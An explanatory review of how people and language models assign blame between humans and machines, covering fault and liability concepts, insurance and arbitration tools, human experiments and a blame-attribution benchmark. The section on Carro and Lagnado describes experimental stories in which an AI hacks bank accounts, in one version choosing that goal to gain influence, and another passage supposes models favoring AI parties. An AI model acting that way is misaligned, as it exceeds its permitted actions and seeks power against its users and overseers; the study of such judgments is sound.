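# Blame Biases in Language Models Used to Judge Fault and Liability

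## Fault, blame and liability, and where language models now judge them

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to help people decide who was responsible for a loss. An insurance adjuster may get a suggested split of the fault for a collision, and an arbitrator may get a draft decision. A fault-judging model is one that decides or recommends how to assign fault. It has a blame bias if the blame it assigns changes with some feature of a party that should not matter. One such feature is whether the party is a human or a machine, and a growing share of disputes involve both people and automated systems. Researchers have rarely tested whether this feature changes the blame that language models assign, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks or from experiments on people.

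Suppose a car is under shared control, so that a driving system steers and brakes while a driver must watch the road and step in when needed. A pedestrian walks out ahead of the car. Neither the system nor the driver brakes, and the car hits the pedestrian. An insurer gives a language model a file containing the driver's and pedestrian's statements, the police report and the car's log. The model proposes that the driver bear 60% of the fault, the company that made the driving system 30%, and the pedestrian 10%. The numbers are made up, but the example is enough to separate four things that everyday speech does not distinguish.

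Causal responsibility is how far a party's act or omission brought about the harm. Lawyers call an act or omission a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The driver's failure to brake in time, the system's failure to do so, and the pedestrian's step into the road are all but-for causes of the injury, so causation alone gives no reason to prefer 60/30/10 to some other split.

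Blame is moral criticism of a party for the harm, and it depends on more than causation. If one driver fails to brake while reading messages, and another fails to brake after the manufacturer told them to relax, both contribute to the harm in the same way, but most people would not blame them equally.

Fault is a legal finding that a party fell short of a required standard and so contributed to the harm. American negligence law generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, a study of mock jurors. The driving system cannot be at fault in this sense, however badly it performed, because it is not a legal person under current tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Nobody can sue it, and it cannot compensate anyone. That is why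 the model's answer lists the manufacturer instead of the system.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or repair it. It usually follows from fault, but some rules do not require fault. For example, a manufacturer can owe money for a defective product even if nobody shows that the manufacturer was careless. Writers do not always distinguish these words. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, use "blame" and "fault" interchangeably for what jurors find.

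Comparative negligence reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If the pedestrian lost $100,000 and bears 10% of the fault, they can recover $90,000. Each additional percentage point of fault that a model assigns to the pedestrian costs them $1,000. A point can cost far more in states that bar recovery once the victim's fault passes some threshold.

### How people get from harm to blame

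It helps to know what should go into a model's percentages before comparing them with anything. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) give one answer in *A Theory of Blame*. Their Path Model describes how people, not language models, arrive at blame.

Blame begins when an observer notices an event that breaks a norm, such as a pedestrian lying injured in the road. The observer then looks for an agent who caused it. If there is none, the observer may feel sad or angry but has no target for blame. The agent must also be subject to the norm, able to understand and remember norms, and able to intentionally adjust its behavior. For this reason, people blame infants little or not at all. Whether a driving system qualifies is open to dispute, and an observer who thinks it does not will rule it out before asking how well it performed.

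The observer next considers whether the agent caused the harm intentionally. If the driver had run the pedestrian down on purpose, the observer would consider the driver's reasons, since self-defense lowers blame and revenge raises it. In the shared-control case nobody intended harm, so the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Capacity is both mental (foreseeing the event) and physical (being able to stop it). According to the model, people blame an agent for an unintended harm only if they ascribe or assume both obligation and capacity.

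Malle and colleagues argue that people usually settle obligation before capacity because it takes less information, often no more than the agent's role. In their example of a pedestrian killed in traffic, observers know immediately that drivers have an obligation to prevent such events, and move on to capacity. A human driver's obligation is therefore settled as soon as the file identifies them as a driver. A driving system's obligations are harder to settle because they depend on what its maker promised and on which roads and conditions its maker designed it for.

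The way an event is described can affect judgments of capacity. Malle and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Creyer and Gürhan in which participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. A claims file that dwells on a driver's failure to brake could plausibly increase blame in the same way.

Malle and colleagues also distinguish blaming an agent from judging that an act was wrong. People can call an act "just wrong" without explanation, but someone who says that the driver deserves blame has to be able to say why. The acceptable reasons are largely the ones on the path: the driver caused the harm, should have prevented it, and could have prevented it. This makes their model useful for breaking a verdict into separate judgments. Nguyen and colleagues turned its steps into yes-or-no questions about the victim,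 the user and the deployer in four invented cases of harm involving AI, and found that the factors reliably predicted how the three parties' faults compared.

Other evidence supports the Path Model less clearly. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for the obligation step is sparse, because most experiments hold obligation constant. Mandel (2010), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, tested whether causality, controllability and foreseeability predicted how much blame people assigned, and only ratings of causal impact did. It is probably safer to treat the Path Model as a list of what should count than as a complete description of how people assign blame. Whether language models follow anything like it is a separate question.

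### Where models propose or shape findings of fault

Car insurers routinely divide fault by percentage. After a collision, an insurer often pays its own customer and then tries to recover the money from the other driver's insurer, a process called subrogation. Verisk, which sells software to insurers, counts roughly 2.4 million such demands and 1.2 million arbitration disputes a year among members of the US industry's arbitration service. It complains that overworked adjusters too often hold their own customer responsible for the whole loss. In its example, a car turning left across several lanes clears three of them and is hit in the fourth by a driver who had a clear view and time to react. Verisk thinks fault in that case should be split 70/30 or 60/40 rather than 100/0.

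Verisk's product transcribes a recorded statement and uses it to fill in a set of investigation questions, alongside a diagram of the impact and the relevant state law. It then gives the adjuster a suggested range for the liability split, with points for and against to use in negotiation. Verisk does not credit the range to a language model. Shift Technology, another vendor, advertises an "agentic" AI product that estimates liability from incident details, witness statements, police reports and local law, updates the estimate when new documents arrive, and writes summaries for negotiation and arbitration. Shift tested 21 language models for its *State of AI in Insurance Report*, which lists subrogation liability assessment among the uses that newer reasoning models have made possible.

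These sales pages show that insurers can buy model-proposed fault splits, but not how many do. Insurers themselves describe more modest uses. Travelers, a large US insurer, has an assistant built on OpenAI's models that takes calls from customers filing car damage claims, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). This is intake, before fault is at stake. At Sompo Japan, a model drafts answers to staff questions about coverage. Shunsuke Ishikawa, who leads a development group there, told the Japanese AI program GENIAC (2026) that about 80% of the drafts can go out as they are, but that people still have to make the final check. Asia Insurance Review's *Japan* (2019) reported an earlier Sompo plan to compute fault percentages from dash cam images and GPS data, which is a different technology from a model that reads statements.

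Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best gave US state insurance regulators a similar account in August 2026, according to minutes in the papers of their association, NAIC (2026). He said that AI typically helps claims adjusters with summaries, while systems that act on their own remain mostly in early pilots. When he asked companies how they govern their AI, the most consistent answer was that a human is in the loop. Most of that came from conversation, and he had not seen a great deal of documentation.

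The adjuster can overrule a proposed split, and the other insurer can refuse it. If the two insurers cannot agree, an arbitrator decides. Arbitration Forums, which arbitrates between US insurers, published a notice in July 2026 titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLM) in Arbitration*. It bars arbitrators from using language models to generate or influence a decision and from uploading case information to them. Proofreading may be acceptable if no case data is uploaded. A model may still have influenced the split that an insurer argues for.

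The customer has less say. In Britain the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against insurers, leaves liability to the courts and considers only whether the insurer acted fairly and reasonably. In an early 2026 case, a customer disputed the 50/50 split of liability that the insurer Aviva had accepted. The ombudsman, Sally-Ann Harding, let the split stand, noting that the policy gave Aviva the right to settle the claim as it chose. A driver who suspects that a biased model influenced such a split would get the same limited review.

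The clearest public example of a model that drafts the decision itself comes from arbitration. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (November 2025), the American Arbitration Association announced a tool for disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. Both sides must opt in. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). The parties submit their claims and evidence, the system summarizes them, and each side can correct the summary of its own case. The system then analyzes the claims and drafts an award. The association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) stresses that the award is not final until a human arbitrator has reviewed it, made any changes, signed it and issued it. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that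 the tool had produced no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent.

An arbitrator's signature is a useful safeguard only if the arbitrator has read the decision carefully. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will turn into reviewers of machine output, since people who check a machine's recommendation tend to accept it even when it contains errors. Courts provide a further check, at least on gross failures. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award, unconnected with the American tool, in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation (Mayer Brown, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, 2026). According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the arbitrator's reliance on nonexistent authorities undermined the process, not the use of AI in itself. Anyone can detect an invented citation by looking it up, but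 if a model assigns a driver ten points too much fault, nothing in that single file reveals the error, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time has little chance of noticing it.

Triage comes earlier and binds nobody. The American Arbitration Association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which takes one party's submission and returns a simulated decision to help that party plan or settle. A party told to expect 60% of the fault may well settle on that basis. Moderation, where judging fault means deciding which user broke a rule or started a fight, is the least documented of these uses. The AAA-ICDR Institute lists social media moderation among "emerging arenas" in its introduction to an interview with the founder of Kleros, a platform that settles disputes with crowdsourced juries, but this does not show that language models apportion blame there. The section "Tests on insurance claims,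 legal disputes and moderation" covers how accurate models are at these tasks.

### What counts as a bias

Go back to the driver's 60%. Whether it is too much depends on what one compares it with.

One way to test for bias is to compare two cases that are identical except that one party has been swapped. For example, an experimenter could replace a driving system with a second human driver who has their own brake pedal, and leave the rest of the file unchanged. If the first driver's share of the blame falls from 60% to 45%, the model had assigned that driver 15 more points when they were paired with a machine. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the swap seldom changes only one thing. A second human can clearly be blamed, has a familiar obligation and reacts at human speed, while a driving system has different sensors and limits, and its share legally has to go to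 someone else. Some of the 15 points might therefore be justified. An experimenter who wants to call them bias has to specify in both versions what each party could perceive, could do and was supposed to do.

The model can also be compared with typical human judgment. Suppose several hundred people read the original file and on average give the driver 50%. By this standard, the model looks 10 points too harsh. This may be the best standard available for moral blame, which no court decides, but it includes people's mistakes. Of the 199 American mock jurors whom Nguyen and colleagues recruited, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. No court could act on that finding, so a model that faithfully copied these jurors would be of no legal use.

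The remaining standard is the correct legal result. If a court puts the driver's fault at 70%, the model's 60% is lenient. This standard matters most to whoever has to pay, but it is the hardest to apply, partly because the rules differ between states. According to Verisk, most of these insurance disputes end in a phone call between the two companies. No arbitrator rules on those disputes, and the agreed split shows only what the two insurers would accept. Harding found Aviva's 50/50 split reasonable, which is not the same as finding the parties equally at fault.

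### Rival predictions

A language model that judges fault could err by blaming either the nearest person or the machine. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a human operator who absorbs blame for a system over which they had little control. The Path Model suggests a possible reason, since observers readily assume that a driver had an obligation. In an experiment by Awad and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, people blamed the automated member of a human-machine driving team less when both members made an error. Franklin and colleagues, also cited by Nguyen and colleagues, instead found more blame for automated drivers across the situations they tested. Both results are about people, and a model trained on human writing could have picked up either tendency.

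The third possibility is an AI-favoring bias, in which a language model, itself an AI, might judge AI systems or text they wrote more leniently than the human equivalent. In the shared-control case, this would look the same as blaming the nearest person, since both biases raise the driver's share of blame and lower the manufacturer's. Moving the human from the driver's seat to a remote control room should help distinguish them. A model that blames the nearest person should then blame the human less, while a model that favors AI should still spare the system and blame someone else, perhaps the pedestrian. If an AI assistant rewrites the driver's statement without changing its content, only a model that favors AI-written text should find the driver more believable.

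## How people divide blame between humans and machines

The idea of a moral crumple zone comes from real accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame and the technology appears sound.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the coverage left out the people who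 designed the control room and the managers who had ignored a filter that kept clogging.

Elish saw the same danger in a 2018 Arizona case, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian and the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges. Elish chose cases like these to illustrate the idea, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. To find that out, researchers have to keep the facts the same and vary who was driving, and several groups have done so with human participants.

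### When both drivers fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver drives, while the secondary driver watches and intervenes if the primary makes an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine. A machine that drives while a human watches resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a human who drives while a machine stands ready to override resembles Toyota's Guardian.

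The car hit a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver erred. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver stayed on course toward the pedestrian and the secondary driver did not intervene, so both erred.

In the first study, 786 Americans each read about one kind of car and both kinds of crash. They rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, using 100-point scales. They rated each driver separately, so they could rate one higher without rating the other lower.

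After a bad intervention, the driver who erred got about 64 points more blame than the driver who didn't. Whether the driver who erred was a human or a machine made a difference of only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After a missed intervention, human drivers got about 17 points more blame than machines.

This gap seems to come from leniency toward the machine. When both drivers were machines, participants gave them an average of 68 points. A machine that did the same thing got 57 if it had a human backup and 53 if it was the backup to a human. The drop was larger in the second study, where a machine driving alone got 76 points, one with a human backup got 60, and one backing up a human got 49.

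The researchers found the same direction in all five of their studies, but the size of the gap varied a great deal.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short vignettes about two-driver cars | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short vignettes, with one-driver cars for comparison | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
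| 4 | 375 | Realistic mock newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic mock newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The last row is probably the best guide to what Americans in general think, and its gap is only 2.6 points. Of 40 demographic subgroups, 33 blamed the human more. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let car makers off too lightly and that regulators will feel too little pressure to act. A 2.6-point gap supports that worry much less than a 17-point gap would. The researchers don't settle why people blame the machine less, but they suggest that people may prefer to explain events by voluntary acts and be unsure whether a driving system performs any.

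*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of blame when the human has very little chance to help. Each of 250 people with driving licenses read one of five stories. In every story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails and the car crashes. In one story, the driver had been paying full attention. In the others, the driver had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

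Participants rated the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer separately. They rated the vehicle an estimated 65 points or so below the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points below the driver. Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over. But their view of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver, and they did not shift blame to the manufacturer when the driver's mind had wandered unintentionally.

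This fits poorly with the Path Model of Malle and colleagues, in which people blame someone for an accident only if that person could have prevented it. The participants' written reasons were mostly about obligation. They wrote that the driver had chosen to use such a car, was supposed to supervise it, and should have known what the manual required. However, the stories never said that the driver could not have avoided the crash, and it is reasonable to blame someone for picking a podcast when they should be watching the road. Blaming the attentive driver is harder to justify, but participants blamed that driver only somewhat less than the distracted ones.

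*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because the humans seemed less able to control the vehicle. Beckers and colleagues note that people hold the vehicle or its maker responsible when the driver has no way to override it. Having a steering wheel within reach may be enough for people to keep holding the driver responsible.

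The outcome may also affect how people divide responsibility. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judged cases in which an AI assistant helped a human driver. They held the active assistant less responsible than the driver after a crash, but about equally responsible when there was no crash. Participants seem to have been more willing to give the machine a share of the credit than a share of the blame.

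### One driver at a time

The results look different when people judge a machine with no human driver beside it. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), each participant read about either human drivers or machine drivers making the same mistakes. The first study, with 198 people, compared simple and complex situations. The second, with 317, added novel ones, such as a stationary vehicle that a car can pass only by illegally crossing the center line.

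Participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers in both studies, though the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. In that study, average blame per story also varied with difficulty, from about 73 points in simple situations to 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. The researchers acknowledge that the gap between humans and machines may look small on a 100-point scale. They expect news coverage and social influence to magnify it, but did not test this.

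Participants in a study by Franklin and colleagues thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake. This is evidence against the explanation that people are harsher on machines because they expect them to drive better.

*People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study by Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues on cars that drive themselves while a human supervises. When the automation caused the crash, participants assigned more blame to the automation and its manufacturer, and wanted more compensation for the victim, than when the human caused it. They also judged the crash more severe, whether the victim was injured or died. Liu's group thinks that automation-caused crashes provoke stronger negative feelings, which then increase blame. Despite the title, the finding compares two crashes with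 different causes, not the shares of blame for a single crash.

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* also reports that people blamed autonomous vehicles more than conventional ones in five of six simulated accidents.

Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, offer a more general explanation. They presented Americans with scenarios in which either a human or a machine did something. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) puts the number of randomized experiments at more than 80. People judged a machine's action mainly by how much harm it did. They judged a human's action by harm and intention together, and the researchers' statistical model multiplied the two. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* uses this difference to explain why people judge machines more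 harshly in accidents, which involve harm but little or no intention. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink or reverse when the harm looks deliberate. Researchers have since tried both Liu's and Hidalgo's comparisons on language models.

### Working beside an AI

Driving is an unusual case because most people know what a driver is supposed to do. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examined blame in bank lending instead. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member lending team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human employee. The story didn't indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, so giving more to one member meant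 giving less to the other.

Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of blame when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. For example, when a team had falsified clients' financial information, the employee received about 65 points when working with an AI and 51 when working with a colleague. The result was similar when the team made a filing error that only created extra work for another team (65 versus 54).

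People even assigned themselves more responsibility when they were paired with an AI than with a colleague. In the first study, participants who imagined being on the team assigned themselves an average of 48 of the 100 points of responsibility when working with an AI, slightly less than half, and 41 when working with a colleague. In a later study about loans that applicants could not afford, the figures were 59 and 48.

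Nyilasy and colleagues think the explanation is perceived autonomy, meaning how independently each team member seems able to act. In the second study, participants attributed more of the team's autonomy to the human when the other member was an AI. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, about 5 of the 12 points passed through perceived autonomy. The researchers also tested whether working beside an AI threatens people's self-worth and whether people blame an AI less because they see less of a mind in it, but neither explained the effect.

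The autonomy result has a weakness, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and used similar sliders for both. Someone who had just blamed the human might have rated the human as more autonomous to be consistent. The studies were also not preregistered.

The result on minds differs from the finding in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024). In its first study, 180 people divided responsibility for misconduct by an AI, such as labeling photos of Black people as gorillas, among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of mind they saw in the AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. Perhaps seeing a mind in an AI matters more when the alternative is a distant company than when it is a close colleague, but nobody has compared the two directly.

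### When readers know who did what

Unlike the bank stories, the three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) told their 628 participants who had erred. A human and a machine each acted autonomously in settings such as driving, medicine and the military, and one could violate a norm while the other conformed to it. Participants blamed the violator more, by a similar amount whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, more blame for one party went with less for the other, regardless of which was human. Failing to find a difference between human and machine violators is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, but the result fits what Awad and colleagues found when only one driver erred.

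*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied the AI's autonomy directly instead of asking about it afterward. In the study's stories, a user and an AI system both contribute to hacking bank accounts. In the low-agency version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking, and it obeys. In the medium-agency version, the user only asks for money, and the AI decides to hack. In the high-agency version, the AI also sets the goal of making money, because it has concluded that money would increase its influence.

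Participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame on separate 100-point scales. When the AI followed orders, they gave the user 87 points and the AI 47. When the AI chose the method, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference (49 for the user and 73 for the AI). Ratings of causal responsibility moved in the same direction.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human. This allows a comparison between a human and an AI in the same role:

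| Role | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Is asked for money and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed a human more than an AI in the same role. But an AI that chose to hack got far more blame than a human who had only asked it for money, so a party's actions could matter more than whether it was human or AI. The original and swapped versions were tested in separate experiments with different participants, and every story involved the same crime, so the exact differences in blame may not hold in other cases.

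Two further experiments added another party to the story. Adding a developer who had skipped or ignored safety tests lowered ratings for the human user, especially when the AI had chosen to hack, but hardly affected ratings for the AI. Splitting the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28 in the medium-agency version. The user's actions had not changed, and because each party was rated on a separate scale, blaming one more did not require blaming another less. A related question, from Nguyen and colleagues' study of mock jurors, is how people assign blame when the law does not let them hold the AI at fault.

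### Separate and joint judgment

The disagreement may come from how the driving experiments were designed. In Franklin and colleagues' study, each participant judged one kind of driver (separate judgment), and the researchers compared ratings across participants. In Awad and colleagues' study, participants judged a human and a machine involved in the same crash (joint judgment). Perhaps people judge a machine harshly on its own, but less harshly when they can blame a human instead. Edmond Awad worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not between rival laboratories.

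The best evidence for this explanation is the fall from 76 points for a machine driving alone to 60 or 49 for a machine sharing control with a human. A full test would also need to show whether people who judge each driver alone blame a lone machine more than a lone human for the same crash. Awad and colleagues included cars driven by a lone human and by a lone machine in their second study, but they report comparisons only between the lone machine and the machines in shared control.

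Several results don't fit this pattern. In Carro and Lagnado's study, which used joint judgment, participants blamed the AI more whenever it chose to hack. Carro and Lagnado also cite work by Brailsford and colleagues in which people assigned AI systems more of the responsibility in everyday collaboration. Meier and colleagues put both parties in the same event and found no tendency to favor either. In Liu's experiments, a human was supervising the car, but participants still judged the automation more harshly when it caused the crash.

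People don't reliably blame the machine more when they judge it separately from a human, either. The role-swap table compares humans and AI systems across different files, and the humans did worse in every row. Carro and Lagnado also cite Stuart and Kneer (2021), who found that people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a corporation for the same agricultural decision. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites a study of bail decisions in which people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a drone experiment in which people held a human pilot far more responsible for canceling a strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. A researcher who asked only about canceling could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who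 asked only about launching.

What each party did explains more of these results than format does. If one party clearly did wrong, people mostly blame that party. If both did, or if nobody knows which did, people tend to blame the one that seems freer to decide, usually the human. Meier and colleagues described machines that acted autonomously, which may be why their participants did not hold the human to a higher standard. Hidalgo's account covers the remaining result, the extra blame for lone machines in traffic accidents. On that account, intention matters less when people judge machines, so a lack of it excuses machines less. The account also fits the human who chose to hack bank accounts and got 94 points against the AI's 74, since that harm was deliberate. It fits less well with the human who only asked for money and still got 50 points against the AI's 26.

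Whether people judge the human and the machine separately or together may still affect how they assign blame, even when the conduct described is the same. To test this properly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read about the same crash with a human driver, a machine driver or both, and describe equally well what each driver could see and do.

In the shared-control case from the previous section, neither the driver nor the driving system braked. This is a missed intervention, so people would probably blame the driver somewhat more than the system, by 3 to 17 points on the scale that Awad and colleagues used. If the driver had instead braked in time and the system had released the brake, most people would blame the system, and a language model that copied human judgment faithfully would do the same.

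## How closely language models follow human judgments of blame

People blame a human driver or a driving system mainly for what each did, and blame the human somewhat more when both fail. Researchers have mostly tested whether language models follow human judgments of blame by using stories in which every party is a person. These tests can show whether models weigh intentions, knowledge and duties as people do, but not whether they treat a machine differently from a human.

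### A benchmark built on theories of blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 language models with two experts in social psychology. Its benchmark has 7,639 questions, in English and Chinese, about how responsible or blameworthy someone is for a bad outcome. Of these, 4,776 come from vignettes modeled on psychology research, about events such as a crash during a driving test, an allergic reaction, a drowning and a military accident. The other 2,863 come from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum (AITA), where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask who was in the wrong. A language model rewrote those posts as short third-person stories, but the experts supplied all the answers.

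Each question is about one person in a story, and the possible answers are no, low, medium and high. Separate questions cover responsibility and blame. Yu and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean how far a person is accountable for the outcome, given their control over it and excuses such as not knowing. This is broader than causal responsibility.

The vignettes vary five features of a person's conduct. Yu and colleagues call them dimensions and take them from several theories, including the Path Model of Blame:

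- Intention: whether the person acted deliberately, even if they did not want the harm.
- Voluntariness: whether the person acted freely, without orders or strong pressure.
- Foreknowledge: whether the person knew, or should have foreseen, that the act could cause the harm.
- Controllability: whether the person had the practical means to prevent the harm.
- Obligation: whether the person had a duty to prevent it, for example as a parent or supervisor.

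In one vignette, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings, A or B, during an artillery exercise. The order goes through a platoon leader to a soldier, and the general lets the platoon leader choose the building. Workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader and the soldier know this, but the general does not. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, which injures the workers.

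As in the shared-control crash, causation does little to distinguish the parties, while the dimensions do more. The platoon leader knew about the workers and was free to choose the empty building. The soldier also knew, but acted under orders. The general acted freely but did not know about them, and had left a safe option open. Yu and colleagues don't give the experts' answers for this story, but under the theory the platoon leader is most to blame. Who comes second is less clear, because it depends on whether the general should have checked the buildings and whether the soldier could have refused or spoken up.

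A model might rank these three people correctly and still choose the wrong levels, for example by giving the soldier "medium" when the experts gave "low". Yu and colleagues therefore report two measures. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that exactly match the experts'. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the model's ranking of the people in a vignette matches the experts' ranking. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

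| | Accuracy, responsibility | Accuracy, blame | Rank correlation, responsibility | Rank correlation, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on each measure | 56.9% | 60.0% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average of 9 models accessed through company services | 54.5% | 52.6% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Average of 23 open models | 38.6% | 34.8% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Answering "high" every time | 42.7% | 31.5% | – | – |

The average model did poorly compared with the last row, which is calculated from the benchmark's answer counts. Across all 32 models, accuracy on responsibility averaged 43.1%, about the same as answering "high" every time. Accuracy on blame averaged 39.8%, a clearer improvement over the last row. The nine company models did better on both, although most are smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

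Bigger models agreed with the experts more. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the logarithm of size accounted for 77% of the variation in their accuracy and 81% of the variation in their rank correlation. Google's Gemma 3, for example, matched the experts on 32% of responsibility questions with 1 billion parameters, 43% with 4 billion and 50% with 27 billion. But three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also improved, from 38% to 42% to 48%, so size is not the whole explanation.

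Changing the instructions helped less. Asking models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 43.1%. Telling them to consider the five dimensions by name gave 41.9%, and telling them to review their first answer made no difference.

Some of the disagreement is probably about where "low" ends and "medium" begins. The experts were given written definitions of the four levels and a practice round, while the models' instructions only listed the four words. Different cutoffs would help explain why the models ranked people better by blame than by responsibility, even though they matched the experts' exact level less often for blame. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found a similar problem in a benchmark that grades models' essays on moral dilemmas against philosophers' checklists. Essays by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71%. When they asked the model to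 write a checklist, as the philosophers had, its checklist covered 89% of what was in the philosophers' version. A low score can therefore come partly from how researchers ask the question.

Stories about supervisors and the people they supervised were among the hardest for Grok-4.3. Its rank correlation for responsibility was 0.23 in these stories, compared with 0.32 for chains of command and 0.67 when the people had no special authority over each other. The correlation is a crude measure for the supervision stories because they had only two people to rank, and the experts also agreed less often about them. Still, these stories are the closest to a car under shared control, where the driver must supervise the driving system. A model that struggles to compare a supervisor with an intern may also struggle to compare the driver with the system.

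### The cases that the experts disagreed on

The experts gave the same answer to 86.8% of the 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues discarded the other 1,161, which removed about 11% of the vignette questions and 17% of the Reddit ones. This leaves one clear answer to compare each model with, but it also removes many of the hardest cases. If two trained people with the same guidelines can't agree whether someone deserves low or medium blame, the story is probably a close call.

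Insurance disputes include many close calls, because insurers who agree on how to split fault don't end up in a dispute. A model's accuracy on the remaining questions may therefore overstate how well it would do on contested claims. For those claims, it would make more sense to compare the model's answers with the spread of answers from many people than with a single correct level. Two experts are also too few to represent the public or a jury. Yu and colleagues warn against using the benchmark's labels or the models' answers to decide insurance compensation or legal cases.

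### Reading and shifting a model's internal states

A model can give the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. To look for the reasons, Yu and colleagues recorded the internal states of five small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, just before each model answered a question. An internal state, also called a hidden state, is the long list of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text.

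They then trained a probe for each dimension. A probe is a simple classifier, which in this case estimates the probability that a dimension is present as

p = σ(w·z + b),

where z is the internal state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For the vignettes, they trained each probe on seven types of story and tested it on the eighth. A probe for obligation might learn from drownings and laboratory accidents, for example, and then have to recognize obligation in a military strike.

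In the three largest of the five models, probes for intention and obligation were close to 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for foreknowledge were less accurate, especially in the two smallest models. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%, so the method doesn't find patterns where there are none. In the three larger models, the probes were also mostly more accurate than a classifier that saw only the story's text, which suggests that they picked up more than telltale words. The probes worked about equally well at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

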